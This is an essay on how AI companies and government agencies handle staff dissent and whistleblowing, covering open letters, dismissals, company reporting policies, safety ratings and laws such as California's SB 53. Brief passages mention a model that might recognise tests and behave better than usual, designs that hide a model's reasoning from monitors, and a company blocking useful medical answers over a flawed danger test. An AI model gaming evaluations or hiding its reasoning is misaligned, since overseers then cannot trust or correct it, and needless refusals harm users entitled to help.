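Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what competition would make it do later. He also objected to both companies' plans to build AI systems that improve themselves. He was more a dissenter than a whistleblower, because he disclosed no hidden misconduct and objected to something Anthropic did openly. He thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify going faster.

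Anthropic began trading on the stock market that same November, at a value of more than $1 trillion. Most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Rich employees can afford to resign or risk dismissal, so staff whose shares have vested may criticise the company more. Recent recruits, most of whose shares have not yet vested, may become more careful.

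### Staff who criticise their employer and stay

There is also good evidence that AI companies tolerate dissent. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees replied in agreement. Few large companies would be pleased if a senior employee endorsed such a resignation to an audience of 100 million.

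OpenAI hired Balesni and Korbak after they had argued in public for keeping models' reasoning readable, so it presumably knew their views. Balesni could post a proposal on the subject in a company channel that included the chief scientist, and he discussed it with a board member. Thezvi quotes an outside admirer of the three who says they also defended OpenAI against criticism they thought was unfair.

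The largest display of open disagreement was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that they represented 8–10% of the staff of the leading companies. The three dismissed researchers say that nearly 400 signers worked for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. Anthropic and OpenAI both later endorsed the idea, and no one has reported that either company dismissed large numbers of people for signing.

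Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. If a company were willing to dismiss ten signers, each signer would face a 50% risk in a group of 20 but only a 2.5% risk in a group of 400. The signers also wanted the US government to slow every company down. A researcher who says that her company should stop while its rivals continue is asking much more of it, because it would fall behind. Signing may have been harder at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a slowdown.

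About nine in ten employees did not sign. Some may have been afraid to, but others surely thought a slowdown was unnecessary or harmful, for instance because it would delay useful medicines. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI now favour pacing, so employees there who disagree hold the less comfortable opinion. A company that wants to show it tolerates dissent should make sure they can publish their arguments too.

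### The four principles of "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from warning the public about risks that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover.

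Seven of the 13 gave their names, and only one of those seven, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for a company the letter was about. The other six signed anonymously. The signers asked companies to accept four principles, which companies have adopted to very different degrees:

| Principle | What companies have done since |
|---|---|
| Companies will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares or other earned benefits | OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped their standard non-disparagement terms |
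| Staff and former staff can report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and a qualified independent body | OpenAI published a reporting policy in October 2024, and Anthropic prepared to publish its own in late 2025. OpenAI's channels run through its own legal team |
| Companies support open criticism and let staff raise risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets | Some staff criticise their employers openly, but the October 2026 dismissals have made others doubt that they can |
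| Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed | No leading AI company appears to have accepted this |

The fourth principle is the most controversial because somebody has to decide when other procedures have failed. The signers accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous procedure if one exists. But if a company examines a researcher's warning and rejects it, she may feel that the procedure has failed while the company thinks it has worked. An independent body that could declare a concern unresolved would help, since the researcher would no longer be the only judge of her own case.

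The first principle covers vested shares but not unvested ones. A company that complied with it fully could still dismiss a critic the day before her first shares vested, if it gave another reason. Extending the principle would require the company to let some shares vest after a dismissal, perhaps those due in the following year, unless an outside reviewer confirmed serious misconduct.

### The companies' case for limits

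A company that has spent billions of dollars developing a model has reason to keep its design from competitors. Transformer acknowledges that executives also fear staff could release any trade secret they liked and call it whistleblowing. If that happened often, companies would stop telling their safety researchers anything important. Confidentiality can therefore help dissenters, because it allows managers to share evidence with them.

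Security is an even stronger reason for secrecy. NDTV reports that anyone at OpenAI who could read its code could also see the technical details of many projects, and that some staff thought this reckless. A stolen model could give a hostile government or a criminal its abilities without its safeguards. Some information is also dangerous, such as the exact prompts that make a model explain how to build a weapon. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model designs, because the company considers the risk of a leak too high.

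But secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Suppose employees act independently, and each one with access to a design has a 1% chance of spotting a serious flaw and objecting to it, and a 0.1% chance of leaking the design within a year. These figures are invented.

| People with access | Chance that somebody objects to the flaw | Chance that somebody leaks the design |
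|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A company that cuts access from 1,000 people to 20 becomes much safer from leaks but also much more likely to miss a flaw. It could reduce the risk of missing one by choosing the 20 carefully. If five of them were safety researchers from outside the project, each with a 20% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that somebody objected would rise from 18% to 72%. At least one of the five should be known to doubt the company's usual assumptions about risk, whether because they seem too alarming or too relaxed.

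Confidentiality rules become unfair to dissenters when they can't explain a danger without revealing a secret. Someone who believes that a new design will hide a model's reasoning can't fully explain her fear without describing the design. She could still tell the public that her company is considering a change that would make its models harder to monitor, or give the details to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. To do either, she needs to know in advance what she may say and to whom. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, and OpenAI could write most of them on a single page. The rules should apply equally to an employee who leaks something flattering, such as an impressive test score before a launch.

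Investigating leaks can also frighten people who have not leaked anything. AIWI relays a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search staff messages, email and documents, and used it to find out who had access to leaked information. A company may need such a tool to look for spies, but the tool could also identify an employee who had written to a regulator. The company could require an outside lawyer to approve each search and delete anything about lawful complaints from the results before managers saw them.

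Companies also have to make decisions and act on them. A firm with 5,000 employees can't let each of them veto a launch, or reopen a decision every week because one engineer remains unconvinced. After a proper discussion, managers may reasonably expect her to do her job or move to another project, but they should not expect her to say that she agrees. If the launch goes badly, her written objection will help the company work out what it missed. Keeping her on the staff does little harm even if the launch goes well.

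## Formal dissent channels, company policies and whistleblower law

A written objection is more useful if someone has to answer it. For decades, some government agencies have had formal dissent channels that require officials to respond. The experiences of people who used these channels are a rough guide to what staff at AI companies could expect.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department gave its diplomats a right to dissent in February 1971, during the Vietnam War. It intended dissent to "remain, at least in the first instance, in-house". According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the chairperson of the Open Forum, a staff discussion group, objected that the new procedures did not require anyone to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department created the Dissent Channel and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for answering messages sent through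 it.

The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the procedure for sending dissent messages. Any American employee of the department or of three related agencies could send one, but contractors, retired staff and foreign employees could not. Senders did not need their supervisor's approval, although they were supposed to try ordinary channels first. Messages had to be about foreign policy, and complaints of fraud or mismanagement went to the inspector general, so the department handled dissent separately from whistleblowing.

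The Policy Planning Staff had two working days to acknowledge a message and normally 30 to 60 to give a substantive reply. It also had to send copies straight away to the Secretary of State and other senior officials, so an ambassador could not stop a junior diplomat's argument from reaching the Secretary.

Dissenters signed their messages, so the channel relied on confidentiality to protect them. Officials who revealed a dissenter's identity or retaliated could lose their jobs. Supervisors could not hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation, and the inspector general investigated complaints of reprisal. A diplomat could file a grievance about a hostile evaluation, but the rules included no way to appeal the reply to a dissent message, even if the reply was lazy.

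Few people used the State Department's Dissent Channel. Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to *The Foreign Service Journal*. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* says the number of messages is difficult to track.

Alfred Atherton, a former head of the Foreign Service's personnel system, thought that a decline in use might be a sign of success, because diplomats could express other views while policy papers were being drafted. But the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* notes that Washington staff wrote most of those papers, which may have been part of the problem. A low number of messages is consistent with both explanations, and also with diplomats being afraid to dissent.

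The channel's effect on policy is also disputed. The Foreign Service Journal claims that messages often fed into discussions or prompted reviews, and that some influenced leaders years later. Some people credit a 1992 message about American inaction in Bosnia with helping bring about the Dayton peace agreement. But leaders may change their minds because of events rather than messages, and recent messages remain classified, so outsiders can't check most of these claims.

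Other messages clearly failed. In early 1975 Samuel Peale, a diplomat in the United Arab Emirates, learned that the United States would restore full relations with Sudan, where assassins had killed two American diplomats, one of them his former colleague. His ambassador thought Peale's protest unsuitable for ordinary channels and suggested the Dissent Channel, which supervisors can use to avoid handling an awkward message themselves. The policy did not change, and the ambassador described the reply as "typically mealy-mouthed", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation.

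The protection also depends on the attitude of those in power. In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that officials who objected should accept the programme or leave. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that in 2025 a group of staff from USAID, the foreign aid agency, won an award for a dissent message whose existence the Secretary of State had publicly denied. Confidentiality makes such a denial easy, because the staff would break the rules by publishing the message to disprove it.

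### Technical disagreements at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, has a procedure that would suit researchers better. An employee can file a "differing professional opinion" to challenge one of the agency's technical, legal or policy positions, for example by arguing that a reactor is dangerous or that an expensive safety rule achieves nothing.

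At the NRC, a three-person panel reviews a dissenter's opinion, and one member comes from a list the dissenter proposes. The head of the responsible office reads the panel's report and decides. If the dissenter disagrees with the decision, she can appeal to the agency's executive director, and she can ask the NRC to publish the case file. The State Department's 1998 rules gave dissenters none of these rights.

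Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new information about earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014 and then his appeal. His argument and the agency's answer eventually became public, so other engineers could assess both.

Managers still make the final decision at the NRC. If the whole agency shares a mistaken assumption, a dissenter may receive two careful answers that both rest on it. Letting her choose one panel member helps only if she can find somebody who doesn't share the assumption.

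NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer wrote an email calling this decision wrong but never sent it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both the foam and NASA's culture, including barriers that kept engineers' worries from reaching the people in charge.

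Under NASA's later rules, someone who took part in a decision can agree with it, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If she files one, she and the manager write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, both positions and the reasons for them. The document then goes to the next level of management, and can go as far as the head of NASA.

The joint document is a good idea for AI safety, where people often argue about a risk without first establishing what they disagree about. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to release and her manager thinks it is safe. They may find that they agree on every test result and disagree only about whether the model could have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. A senior manager can investigate that question, or pay for a new experiment, more easily than he can settle a general argument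 about danger.

NASA's second option, to disagree but support the decision, is also useful because it lets an engineer record her disagreement without starting a dispute and shows the manager how many people have doubts. If eight of ten engineers on a team choose it, the manager should probably reconsider the decision, even though nobody has filed a dissent.

### Self-censorship at the IMF and open letters at two agencies

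A dissent channel can't help people who have decided not to speak. In a 2011 report on why the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, among other causes. It found that many economists worried about contradicting their superiors, and some believed they could not be very critical of the IMF's largest member countries. The office considered self-censorship a significant factor even where there was no open pressure.

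The largest member countries also provide most of the IMF's money, so its economists were in a similar position to researchers at a nonprofit with one dominant donor. The comparison is imperfect because those countries sit on the IMF's board and can dispute its reports before publication. But the finding supports the suspicion that people anticipate what a funder wants, though there is little evidence of this in AI safety.

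In the summer of 2025, employees of two American agencies bypassed the usual channels and published open letters. In June, more than 300 staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of them anonymous, criticised research cuts and what they saw as political interference. They called their letter the Bethesda Declaration, after the Great Barrington Declaration of 2020, in which the NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, had attacked official COVID-19 policy. Bhattacharya said that respectful dissent in science was productive, and later met some of the signers. In November, the NIH put one of the letter's organisers on leave. She had also criticised the administration in other public statements, so the letter may not have been the reason.

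Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent" at the end of June, accusing the agency's leaders of ignoring science and harming public health. More than 170 signed it by name. Within days the EPA put about 140 employees on leave and accused them of undermining the administration's agenda. It later suspended some without pay and dismissed several.

Both groups worked for the same government and had civil service protection, but their leaders treated them very differently. A researcher considering signing such a letter would have had to guess how the head of her agency would react. The law might help her afterwards, but even if she won her job back after a year of hearings, she would have lost that year, and her colleagues would have seen it happen.

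### What AI companies promise in writing

AI companies have copied other industries' whistleblowing policies more closely than the NRC. OpenAI has published its main policy in full. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025, and the other large companies have released fragments or described their rules to outsiders.

The table combines OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and information about all four companies from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Its index grades AI companies on safety, based partly on their survey answers.

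| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The whole policy | A policy on breaches of the company's safety framework | A general code of conduct | A code of conduct and a harassment policy |
| Safety worries that involve no broken rule | Included | Not in the published policy, but included according to the company | Included, according to the company | Planned, for specific and substantial dangers |
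| Who receives a safety report | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Several people, including a board member or outside body | Planned: a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and a safety director |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the company | Planned for AI risks |
| Published statistics on outcomes | None | None | None | None |

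In a survey published in November 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even if no specific rule had been broken. The document it released a month later covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. The wider protection may exist in policies that Anthropic has not published. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic also has a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

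At OpenAI, the procedure depends on the kind of report. If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to find out whether anyone broke a rule. For some complaints, OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask whether she has suffered retaliation.

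If an OpenAI researcher reports a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior managers or to a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline. It promises to tell the researcher when the review has finished, but not to give written reasons. A diplomat who disagreed with the State Department about a less serious matter, such as fishing rights, had a better claim to an answer than an OpenAI researcher who thinks a model could kill people.

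OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for the difference. An investigator can establish whether somebody stole a laptop, but experts who examine the same model may honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Treating each disagreement as an accusation would also make colleagues defensive. But the NRC gives detailed answers to technical objections without accusing anybody, so OpenAI could do the same.

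The same policy lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as possible misconduct. Someone who discusses a safety worry with a colleague on a private messaging app could therefore be punished for using the app, even if she is protected for raising the worry. OpenAI complained about the use of Signal when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A company may have good reasons to keep its business off private apps, but it should tell staff which confidential channels they can use instead.

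OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. It would struggle to manage staff without this exclusion, but a manager who dislikes a researcher's opinion may give her a poor review and believe the review is honest. OpenAI's policy does not provide for outside reviewers to check whether her work has become worse.

### How much the ratings show

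The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points and averages the scores. The 2025 figures come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and an earlier version it published that July.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
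| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2026, Alibaba and the French company Mistral each scored 0.5, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. By comparison, an international standard for whistleblowing systems scored 8.35 in the July 2025 version.

Much of the improvement may come from companies disclosing more. The institute gives zero when it has no information, so a company can raise its score by answering the survey, without changing anything for its staff. The institute also gives credit for what companies tell it privately, so Google, which has published no full policy, scores slightly higher than OpenAI, which has published one.

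At least one score looks wrong. The institute gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators put questions to someone without learning who she is. OpenAI's policy describes such a system, and the institute had given it full marks for this in November 2025. Correcting the score would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. The small gaps between the top three companies are therefore too small to rely on, unlike the large gap between them and xAI.

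No company scored any points for monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. This is a serious omission, because managers who are careful about retaliating don't usually do it in the first month. If an employee complains in March and her manager blocks her promotion in December, OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days will probably have found nothing.

Good written policies also don't guarantee good behaviour. Meta's score more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, while the company was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director who wrote a critical book. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Future of Life Institute notes that her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

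Statistics on use and outcomes would be more informative than policies. A company could publish how many reports it received, how many led to a change, and what share of the people who made them had left a year later. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing. No leading AI company does so regularly, although Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and once informally told METR something about how the system was used.

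Staff have some reason to be wary of internal channels, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about. Three quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside their companies. But in cases of retaliation that the SEC documented, 95% of the victims had reported internally first, according to AIWI. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator, but they describe different groups, so the real ratio could be quite different.

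Many of the current and former AI company insiders whom AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its survey found it uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected that using the official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on how to report. AIWI does not give percentages for these findings, and people who distrust their employer were probably more willing to talk to it.

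Some evidence also supports internal channels. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This could be because well-run companies both encourage more reports and break fewer laws. Still, the study suggests that a company shouldn't treat an absence of reports as a good sign.

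### Whether an honest difference of opinion counts

Most of these policies deal with wrongdoing or danger. OpenAI goes somewhat further by telling staff it will "protect robust and good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate". Someone who thinks the company should stop building more powerful models could probably raise this as a safety concern. But OpenAI also tells staff that if a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but it gives dissenters no procedure for finding out whether the reasoning was sound.

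A researcher who thinks that OpenAI exaggerates danger is in a worse position. OpenAI defines a safety concern as a worry that its technology could cause harm, but she worries that unnecessary restrictions are making a useful product worse, or that the company's warnings frighten the public needlessly. She also has no misconduct to report, unless she thinks that somebody is lying. She can argue with her colleagues, but the formal channel doesn't cover her concern.

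The NRC's procedure treats both researchers alike because its only test is whether an employee's professional judgement differs from the agency's position. An AI company could write the same test into its policy in one sentence. The policy would also need to say that employees can challenge the design of an experiment, an estimate of risk or a decision not to publish, since researchers disagree about these most often.

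None of the AI companies' policies gives a researcher the right to publish her opinion. The U.S. State Department does not give diplomats that right either. It says it exempts Dissent Channel messages from the review it requires for public statements, but a diplomat who wants to make the same argument in a newspaper may need approval.

### What whistleblower law protects

If a company ignores its own policy, an employee may be able to rely on the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.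 An Illinois measure, SB 315, has matching provisions.

The act covers few people and few dangers. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or a contractor who discovers the same danger may have no protection. The act also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, such as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable teenagers, one at a time, to harm themselves would probably not qualify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* also concludes that few legal safeguards have yet been designed for this industry.

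Older laws fill part of the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that California's Labor Code protects private and public employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside their company. The code would therefore protect the engineer if the danger she reported was also illegal. SB 53 matters most when a company is doing something very dangerous that no law forbids.

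The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It covers more people than SB 53, including former employees, contractors, job applicants and those who help a whistleblower. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

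The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in early November 2026. It would forbid retaliation across the United States against people who report violations of the law, serious security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would protect more people than SB 53, but for much the same kinds of disclosure.

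Suppose a safety researcher in California studies her company's test of whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. She finds that the test is badly designed and that a model that passed it gives amateurs a lot of help. If she reports this to the state's attorney general, SB 53 should protect her, because she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in serious danger.

Now suppose she finds that the test is just as badly designed, but makes harmless models look dangerous. Because of it, the company has blocked thousands of useful answers to medical researchers and told the public that its models are more dangerous than they are. Her work is as careful as before and embarrasses her manager just as much, but she has no danger to report. If the company honestly believed its test, it has probably broken no law either, and it can dismiss her.

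The law would not fully protect her in the first case either. SB 53 covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. If she published her findings in a blog post or conference paper, she would have to rely on other laws or on the company's tolerance.

Governments have good reason not to protect every opinion as strongly as a report of danger. If any disagreement made an employee impossible to dismiss, someone expecting a bad performance review could invent one to keep their job. Courts would also have to decide whether a researcher was dismissed for her views on a benchmark or for poor work on it, and judges know less about benchmarks than her colleagues do. A contract that provides for an outside panel would probably protect most dissent better than a statute.

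### Proposed norms, and channels that absorb dissent

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 focused on openness. In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 supporters, including former employees of AI companies, asked the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then their results. Anthropic published its policy five months later. Transformer reported that another AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that had contacted the company's employees. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 asked for open discussion with safety researchers outside the company, which is closer to a norm of dissent.

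In the Future of Life Institute's description of a healthy company, leaders would publicly praise internal critics. At least 70% of staff would agree, in an anonymous survey, that they could raise safety concerns without fear, and there would have been no credible case of retaliation in the previous two years. Leaks would be rare because the company would deal with problems internally.

These targets are a useful start, but a company could meet some of them for the wrong reasons. A company with 1,000 employees could reach 70% even if 300 were afraid to speak, and those 300 might include most of the people with something unwelcome to say. A lack of leaks may also mean that staff are frightened. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but employees there may be keeping quiet about their concerns. The survey question covers only safety concerns,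 so it misses people who think their company is too cautious about safety.

A better norm for research organisations would combine parts of the agencies' procedures. Any researcher could object to a technical claim, a risk estimate or a decision not to publish, whether she was arguing for more caution or less. She and the responsible manager would first write down what they agreed on, as at NASA. A panel of three, including one person she proposed, would then give her a written answer within 60 working days. If the panel disagreed with her, she could still publish her argument after removing trade secrets and dangerous details.

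Review panels would take little staff time. If a company with 500 researchers received 20 objections a year, and three reviewers each spent 20 hours on every objection, the panels would use 1,200 hours a year, or about two thirds of one full-time employee's working time. A nonprofit with ten employees could not fill a panel from its own staff without including people involved in the dispute, but several nonprofits could lend each other reviewers.

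Critics of such procedures worry that a channel can absorb dissent without anyone acting on it. A manager can point to the channel whenever someone complains that the company doesn't listen. A researcher who might have persuaded her colleagues over lunch may instead spend three months writing a confidential memo that five people read. By the time she gets a reply, the product may already be on sale, and she will have used up her best chance to object. The chairperson of the Open Forum had a similar worry in 1971, and Peale's experience four years later suggests that appointing an office to reply did not resolve it.

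A channel is probably still better than none, because a written objection leaves a record. If the researcher's prediction comes true, nobody can claim the company had no warning. AIWI found that most of the AI and technology whistleblowers it studied had raised concerns internally first and usually went outside only after this failed. A channel that gave serious answers might have kept some of them from going outside, which would also have benefited their employers. But a company can benefit from having a record without ever intending to change its mind, so staff need some way to tell whether their objections could affect its decisions.

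One way to start assessing a dissent channel is to count how many objections succeed. Suppose a company has answered 40 objections in five years and accepted none. If one objection in ten deserved to succeed and the panels judged fairly, the chance of that happening would be only about 1.5%. The likely explanations are that staff raised unusually weak objections or that the panels rejected good ones. An outsider who read ten of the files could probably tell which.

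A company could improve its figures by accepting trivial objections, such as a request to correct a footnote, and rejecting those that would delay a launch. It should therefore report separately on objections that would have cost it money and, where practical, pause the disputed decision while the panel reviews it. A pause of 60 working days would be too long for most launches, so the panel would need a faster procedure for urgent cases, perhaps taking five days. The company could still go ahead afterwards, but only once it had the panel's answer.
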